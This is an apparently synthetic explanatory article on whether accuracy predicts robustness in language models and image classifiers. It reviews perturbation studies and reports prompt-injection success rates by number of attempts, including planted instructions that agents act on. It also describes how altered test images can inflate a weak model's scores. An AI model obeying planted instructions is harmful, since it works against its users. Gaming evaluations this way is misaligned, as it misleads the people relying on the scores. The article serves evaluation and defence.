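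In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accepted a change to a prompt if it kept the expected answer and removed nothing needed to reach it. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. The changes kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged.

Tran (2026) used a judge model to check whether prompts altered with the software tool *perturber* kept their original meaning. The judge model classified all the formatting and padding changes as preserving meaning, but only 74% of the word-level changes. A typo can obscure a question without changing its answer, so models may lose some accuracy on word-level changes because the questions have become harder for any reader.

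### The evidence that accuracy predicts consistency

The main case for relying on accuracy comes from *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* by Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026). They measured consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer to every version. Nine open models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging the tone of film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level problems (GPQA). Each question came in 24 versions, which differed in wording, worked examples in the prompt, stray added characters, and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

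Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Each extra point of performance was associated with 1.05 extra points of consistency. On one dataset, IMDB, all the models scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Existing results from ToRR, a benchmark of ten table-reading datasets, showed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness.

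Ashury-Tahan and colleagues concluded that a model's consistency depends mainly on how well it does the task and much less on its general characteristics. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, since it should improve as benchmark scores do.

#### What the random baseline rules out

A model that is nearly always right will often be consistent simply because it gets every version of a question right. To account for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how consistent each model would be if its mistakes fell at random across questions and versions. For example, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 versions of a question right with probability 0.97²⁴, or 48%. On IMDB this baseline was between 33% and 54%, far below the measured consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, measured consistency exceeded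 the baseline by 63 points on average.

The baseline is easy to beat, however, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and guesses each time on the other ten. Its accuracy is about 95% and its consistency about 90%, while the random baseline is 29%. The 61-point gap shows that the mistakes cluster on hard questions, but not that a more accurate model would answer those questions more consistently.

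Very high accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. If a model answers a question inconsistently, at least one of its 24 answers must be wrong, so a model with 99% average accuracy can be inconsistent on at most 24% of the questions. At 95%, this argument sets no limit. The average also covers the same 24 versions used to measure consistency, so a developer who has only a score from one standard prompt knows less about the model's consistency than this average would show.

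A model also counts as consistent when it repeats the same wrong answer. For example, a model that answered "yes" to every BoolQ question would be perfectly consistent. This is why robustness can be higher than accuracy, as on FinQA, one of the ToRR datasets, where models typically scored around 40% but had robustness of around 50%. Someone who needs right answers has to consider consistency together with accuracy.

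#### Comparing tasks and comparing models

Much of the correlation comes from comparing easy datasets with hard ones, so it is good evidence about which tasks a model will handle consistently. But a developer choosing a model for one task needs to compare models on that task. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, the sampling error on that 22-point difference is about 13 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, a 6-point gap in performance accompanied a 40-point gap in consistency.

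Image classifiers with similar clean accuracy can also differ widely in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only light prompt changes that preserve meaning, and they warn that their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks. They also left out closed models because of cost.

### Accuracy losses and changed rankings

*Brittlebench* tests open models and two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues altered words (for example, by adding typos or splitting them), padded prompts with characters such as quotation marks or blank lines, added framing such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrased questions. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost to the most damaging change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

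| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added framing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest average loss in the October 2026 version of the study is about 21% (Tran quotes 12%, from an earlier version). Each figure in the table is for the worst prompt change in its group, so a typical change does less harm. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU from typos alone.

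High clean accuracy didn't prevent these losses. GPT-5 lost an average of 5.1 points across the four groups, while Qwen3-32B lost 3.6, even though the commercial models were more accurate overall on unaltered questions. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. But when Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, its accuracy rose while its average loss under three damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Combining changes increased the losses, and some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%.

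A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This is a smaller effect than it may seem, because a ranking counts as altered even if only two adjacent models swap places. One such swap lowers the Spearman rank correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, only from 1 to 0.94.

When prompts had no worked examples, clean benchmark scores predicted the order of the models fairly well under some changes and much less well under others. The average correlation between the original and altered rankings was 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and for extra spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or new lines.

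#### Why a better model can look more brittle

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in each model's results into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to changes to the prompt. If a model answers a share q of a question's versions correctly, the changes contribute a variance of q(1 − q) on that question. The model's brittleness score is the average of this variance over all questions, divided by the total variance. It was roughly one half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

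This score can rise as a model improves. The table compares two imaginary models on ten questions, assuming that if a model always gets a question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 6 questions | 9 questions |
| Always wrong | 2 questions | none |
| Right in half the versions | 2 questions | 1 question |
| Accuracy | 70% | 95% |
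| Consistency | 80% | 90% |
| Variance due to the changes | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Total variance | 0.210 | 0.0475 |
| Brittleness score | 24% | 53% |

The stronger model is more accurate and more consistent, but its brittleness score is more than twice as high because so little of its variance comes from difficult questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would still count it as more robust. Romanou and colleagues give a related explanation for why prompt changes account for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that many models now have similar competence on these benchmarks, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording.

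Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. When Tran replaced words with ones that people often confuse them with, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, barely changed for any model. Yet around fifty of each model's answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

### Small models and mistakes in scoring

An apparent loss of accuracy can come partly from the program that marks the answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five prompt templates and 500 questions per dataset. When one template asked five of the models to reason before answering, their average accuracy on ARC-Challenge seemed to drop from 80% to 14%. The marking program checked only the first character of each response, which was now usually the start of a word like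 "Let" or "First". Searching the same responses for the final answer gave an accuracy of 76%, and having the models add a single answer letter to their reasoning gave 81%.

Karmakar and Chatterjee left that template out when they measured spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across templates. Among ten models trained to follow instructions, spread had no reliable relationship with size, with correlations from −0.24 to 0.47 across five datasets. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, the spread was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, a model nearly twice as large.

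One model's accuracy on SST-2 varied by 92 points, so its lowest accuracy was at most 8%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the marking program probably also failed to read many of the model's answers.

Accuracy was a better guide to robustness than model size on ARC-Challenge. Karmakar and Chatterjee report average accuracy and spread there for five models, and in eight of the ten possible pairs, the more accurate model had the smaller spread. Five models is a small sample, and a single bad template both lowers a model's average and widens its spread. Still, the audit is stronger evidence against using size as a proxy for robustness than against using accuracy.

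The confidence that models stated in words was unreliable. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. On three of the five datasets, Mistral-7B almost never gave a confidence figure that a program could read when one paraphrased template was used, so a confidence threshold could not be applied to most of its answers.

### French typing errors and narrow margins

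The French study found much smaller losses. Yu and colleagues removed apostrophes, removed accents or replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. At the higher of two intensities, removing apostrophes affected about 5% of words, while removing accents and adding typos affected about 10%. The table gives accuracy on 3,360 test questions from seven tasks.

| Model | Original text | Altered text, high intensity |
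|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The six models stayed in the same order, and each lost between 0.63 and 1.79 points. Within each family, the larger and more accurate models lost less. Typos alone lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. For this kind of ordinary variation, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on altered text very well.

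Most of the answers that changed had been only slightly more probable than the next option. Yu and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers into quarters by the gap in probability between the two most probable options. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong. A system that rejected answers with small gaps would therefore remove many of those that typing errors can reverse. The logit margin similarly identifies brittle decisions in most adversarially trained image models.

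The same confidence level could still correspond to different accuracy once the text was altered. Among Qwen3-14B's answers with 40% to 50% confidence, 51% were right on the original text and 34% on the heavily altered text. Rescaling the probabilities to match accuracy on the original questions also improved them on the altered ones. Running heavily altered text through a spelling and grammar checker before giving it to the model recovered 0.2 to 0.9 points of accuracy.

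### Added text and conflicting instructions

Golsefid's comparison includes changes that are harder for a model to handle than typing errors. She altered the maths problems at up to five levels of severity and tested four models. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered problems and, for each kind of change, accuracy weighted so that larger changes to the text count more.

| Kind of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
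|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Formatting | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Longer but unneeded context | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Paraphrasing, typing errors and formatting changes did not alter the models' order by accuracy, but adding text reversed the order of the last two. GPT-4o mini was 17 points more accurate than Phi-4-mini on the original problems but 13 points less accurate when the problems came with longer context. Anyone who chose between these two by clean accuracy would have picked the worse one for prompts with a lot of surrounding text.

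Conflicting instructions left the problem intact but told the model to do something else, more forcefully at each level. Golsefid recorded the lowest level at which a model's accuracy dropped below 80% of its original score. All four models reached that point: GPT-4o mini at level 2, Phi-4-mini at level 4, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at level 5. The two most accurate models did not reach it under any other change in the table.

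She also rewrote some problems so that they had no answer, and the correct response was to refuse or point out the flaw. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini responded correctly only 7% to 8% of the time. Phi-4-mini, the least accurate model on ordinary problems, did so 47% of the time. These rewrites change the right answer, so they are not perturbations, but scores on answerable problems would not have predicted the result.

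Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the different ways they changed the prompts. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the type of change made little difference, but all their versions kept the original request and added no competing one. Clean scores predict accuracy fairly well on reworded or mistyped questions. They are less reliable when extra text surrounds the question, which barely affects some models but reduces the accuracy of others by more than a fifth. Clean scores don't show at what point a model will abandon its task for a conflicting instruction.

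### Planted instructions and the number of attempts

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in web pages, emails or files that an AI agent may read on a user's behalf. The attack succeeds if the model acts on them. The length of the added text is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, since a long passage may be no harder to write or more effective than a short one. Testers often count attempts instead, as researchers count queries in black-box attacks on image models. Each attempt takes time and risks detection, but the attacker needs only one success.

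The number of attempts can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

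These figures give two points on a curve like the robustness-perturbation curve, but with the number of attempts in place of the size of the change. The model withstood one attempt in 82.2% of cases and 200 attempts in 21.4%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would reach 79% after eight attempts and practically 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 was only 78.6%, so some cases must be much harder to break than others.

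Later Claude models have much lower rates on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder, another technology news site, gives the results after 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

A rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts doesn't determine the rate after 200. If every case were equally hard, 200 attempts would raise it to about 24%. If 2% of cases were weak and the rest unbreakable, the rate would stay at 2%. The Gray Swan figures also can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.6, because the tests and the number of attempts differ.

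Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an agent would meet, the result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. An attacker who adapted to the model might also do better than the attacks in the test.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. But it says Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

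How an instruction arrives matters for other developers' models too. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

The success rate of planted instructions against Opus 4.6 was 0% in the coding environment and 78.6% in the graphical interface. The model was the same in both, so no benchmark score could by itself have predicted both rates. More accurate models may still resist planted instructions better on average, but the developers' figures cover too few models, in settings that differ too much, to calculate a correlation like those for image classifiers.

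## When accuracy is enough for a decision and what to report beside it

Clean accuracy is enough to choose between two models if attackers will manipulate very few of the inputs and mistakes on those inputs do no more harm than other mistakes. Of the two CIFAR-10 models compared below, the one with higher clean accuracy makes fewer mistakes until attackers manipulate about 7.3% of the inputs. If a mistake on a manipulated input does ten times as much harm as any other, the limit drops below 1%.

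### Expected error when some inputs are manipulated

Suppose attackers manipulate a share q of a model's inputs and the rest are ordinary. The model gets ordinary inputs wrong at its clean error rate (1 minus clean accuracy) and manipulated ones at its robust error rate. Its expected error is

(1 − q) × clean error + q × robust error.

The best standard CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. *VanillaBench* doesn't give its robust accuracy, but 0% at 8/255 is a reasonable assumption. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports 0% robust accuracy for two standard networks with clean accuracies of 92.9% and 95.4%. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

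| Share of inputs manipulated | Expected error, standard model | Expected error, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| 7.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 24.7% |

The two errors are equal when 0.005 + 0.995q = 0.064 + 0.1832q, which gives q = 0.059/0.8118, or 7.3%. For any pair of models where one is more accurate and the other more robust,

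break-even share = clean gap / (clean gap + robust gap),

where the gaps are the differences in clean and robust accuracy. Here they are 5.9 and 75.28 points.

The same calculation gives very different results for the other rankings in *VanillaBench*, again assuming that the standard model has no robust accuracy.

| Ranking | Best standard model, clean | Most robust model, clean / robust | Break-even share |
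|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% / 87.3% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% / 75.3% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% / 62.1% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% / 44.8% | 31.9% |

The break-even share also depends on which standard model is available. On CIFAR-10, the share falls from 7.3% to 3.1% if the standard model has a clean accuracy of 96.0% instead of 99.5%.

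### Costlier mistakes and attackers who choose

If a mistake on a manipulated input does c times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust gap is multiplied by c. With c = 10, the break-even share is 5.9/(5.9 + 752.8), or 0.78%, about one input in 130. With c = 0.1, it is 44%. Carlini and colleagues make the same point without figures, saying that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm. A museum that sorts scans of its own archive is probably in this position, since nobody gains by altering the scans.

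The formula assumes that attackers manipulate a random sample of inputs. An attacker who knows the model would instead pick inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a small change can make it misclassify. These make up 18.3% of inputs for the robust model (93.6% minus 75.28%) and 99.5% for the standard one. If such an attacker manipulates 10% of all inputs, every attack succeeds against either model, so the error is 10.5% for the standard model and 16.4% for the robust one. The robust model's error stops rising once the manipulated share reaches 18.3%, because the attacker has no inputs left that can fool it. The robust model has the lower error only when the share exceeds 24.2%.

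Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Robust accuracy already accounts for many altered versions of the same picture, but an attacker may also be able to start from a different picture. If each new picture has an independent 24.7% chance of fooling the robust model, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten will fool it. The table treats ten attempts as a single case, which counts as a mistake if any attempt succeeds.

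| Assumption | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, mistakes under attack cost 10 times more |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs are a random sample | 7.3% | 0.78% |
| The attacker picks the inputs | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| The attacker tries ten pictures and needs one success | 50.2% | 9.2% |

A higher break-even share means that the robust model protects less, not that the standard model has become safer. Giving up clean accuracy for the robust model is then harder to justify, and limiting the number of attempts may help more than changing the model.

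The share of manipulated inputs, q, may also depend on which model the developer chooses, since more people may attack a model that is easy to fool. The developer should therefore try several values of q rather than rely on the share seen in the past.

### Test data that makes a bad model look good

Someone who can alter the test images can make a bad model appear accurate. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels, about 90% of which were wrong. It classified 9.8% of the clean test images correctly, about the same as guessing. They then used PGD, normally an attack method, to change each test image by at most 8/255 so that the model was more likely to choose the correct label. The model classified 100% of the altered images correctly.

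Checking the labels would not reveal that the pictures had been changed, because the labels are all correct, and people would hardly notice the changes. The method even raised the accuracy of a small, untrained network with random weights from 8.6% to 99.6%.

It exploits the same weakness as an ordinary attack. One standard network classified 95.4% of clean images correctly, none of the images altered to cause mistakes, and all of the images altered to prevent them. If h is the share of a model's mistakes that small changes can hide, then

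apparent accuracy = clean accuracy + h × clean error.

To raise a score from 90% to 100%, a cheat needs to alter only the tenth of the images that the model gets wrong.

Robust accuracy can be inflated too. In *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-faced Attacks*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) repeatedly found a strong attack on each test image, then adjusted the image so that the model would resist it. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 51.72% on the original images and 82.81% on the adjusted ones. Robust accuracy was also inflated when measured with other attacks. Under APGD, for example, it rose from 51.0% to 81.5%.

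Adjusting the images could also reverse a ranking. On the original images, a model by Xu and colleagues was more robust than one by Debenedetti and colleagues (68.6% against 59.7%). On images adjusted to favour each model, the Xu model was slightly less robust (88.7% against 90.2%). Training with a larger perturbation budget reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Zhou and colleagues assumed that the cheat has both the trained model and the test images. The main control is therefore to keep the two apart:

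1. Someone independent of the developer collects and labels the test images, and the developer never sees them.
2. Before receiving the model, the tester records a cryptographic hash of each file. This is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters a pixel.
3. The developer hands over the final model, and the tester checks the hashes immediately before scoring it.
4. The tester then collects a small set of new images and compares the scores. The model trained on random labels would get only about 10 of 100 new images right.

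Hashes do not help if someone alters the scene before the tester photographs it. Tao and colleagues imagine a person disguised as a road cleaner who alters a stop sign on the route of a driving test for autonomous vehicles. A tester can make this harder by choosing the route at the last moment.

### A minimum report

Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Developers may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, if they can easily replace it and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system.

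A useful report on a classifier then needs at least:

- clean accuracy, with its confidence interval and the origin of the test data;
- the robustness-perturbation curve in stated norms, continued until accuracy reaches zero;
- coverage and error among accepted answers at a confidence threshold fixed beforehand, with and without an attack;
- the search effort, including the attacks used, the computation per input and the effect of searching longer;
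- known gaps in the tests.

If a developer can prove that no change within the budget fools the model on certain inputs, the report should include that result too. Unlike an attack, a proof gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs usually cover only the inputs examined.

#### A completed example

A hypothetical online shop uses a classifier to sort small photographs of returned goods into ten product types. The shop automatically pays a refund if the type matches the order, so a customer could gain by getting the model to mistake a cheap item for an expensive one. All the figures are invented.

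| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has a full copy of the model, can alter the image file and wants any wrong label |
| Clean accuracy | 92.0% of 10,000 photographs; 95% interval from 91.5% to 92.5% |
| Test data | Collected by an outside tester; file hashes checked before scoring |
| Images attacked | 1,000 chosen at random; sampling error up to about 3 points either way |
| Search effort | Four kinds of attack with 8,000 passes through the model per image; doubling this lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 0.3 points |
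| Known gaps | No tests of stickers, rotation, blur, poor lighting or photographs from other shops |

The curve has one set of points for each norm:

| L-infinity budget | Robust accuracy | L2 budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0 | 92% |
| 2/255 | 84% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 4/255 | 75% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 8/255 | 55% | 1 | 24% |
| 16/255 | 18% | 2 | 2% |
| 32/255 | 0% | 3 | 0% |

The tester set the confidence threshold at 70% using separate clean images, then applied it to the 1,000 photographs. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

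| Test | Answers accepted | Of those, wrong | Coverage | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 36 | 90% | 4% |
| Attack that seeks confident wrong answers | 950 | 380 | 95% | 40% |
| Attack that changes only confidence | 586 | 76 | 59% | 13% |

The model labels about 92 of every 100 ordinary photographs correctly. If a skilled attacker makes changes that most people would not notice, it labels about 55 correctly, and a better attack might lower that further. The shop's system sends 10 of every 100 ordinary photographs to staff, and 4% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Under attack, it accepts more answers, and 40% of those it accepts are wrong. Nobody has tested what happens when a customer puts a sticker on the item or photographs it in the dark.

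The shop can also use the report to estimate the effect of repeated attempts. The attack made the system accept a wrong answer for 38% of the photographs. If a customer submits five different photographs, each with an independent 38% chance of success, at least one will succeed 91% of the time. The shop should therefore limit resubmissions or have a person check them.

### What the law and technical standards require

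The European Union's AI Act treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements for high-risk systems. These systems include some safety components of regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of all three but sets no numerical minimum. In the instructions for use, providers must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

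The Act uses "robustness" differently from most machine-learning research. Its robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Its cybersecurity paragraph covers adversarial examples and manipulated training data, but does not mention altered test data by name. A provider that tests only for blur and sensor faults has therefore not dealt with the attacks listed there.

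These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

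A product that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

Companies that follow a harmonised standard, once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal, gain a legal presumption that they comply with the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked for separate specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They are at different stages:

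| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Draft |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Submitted for public comment in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality-management standard, which covers how a provider organises its work, as the first published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, gives the date it became applicable. The details of the other three standards come from StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page for accuracy, DIN's page of the same name for robustness and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page for cybersecurity. An earlier draft combined accuracy and robustness, according to a guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA.

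ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, is already available, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines common terms for testers to use when describing attacks, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness claim must specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. It criticises the planned European standards for lacking this detail. The invented shop's report specifies both by giving the share of correct labels under changes of stated sizes in two norms. Article 15 prescribes neither a norm nor a budget, so for now providers have to choose and justify their own.
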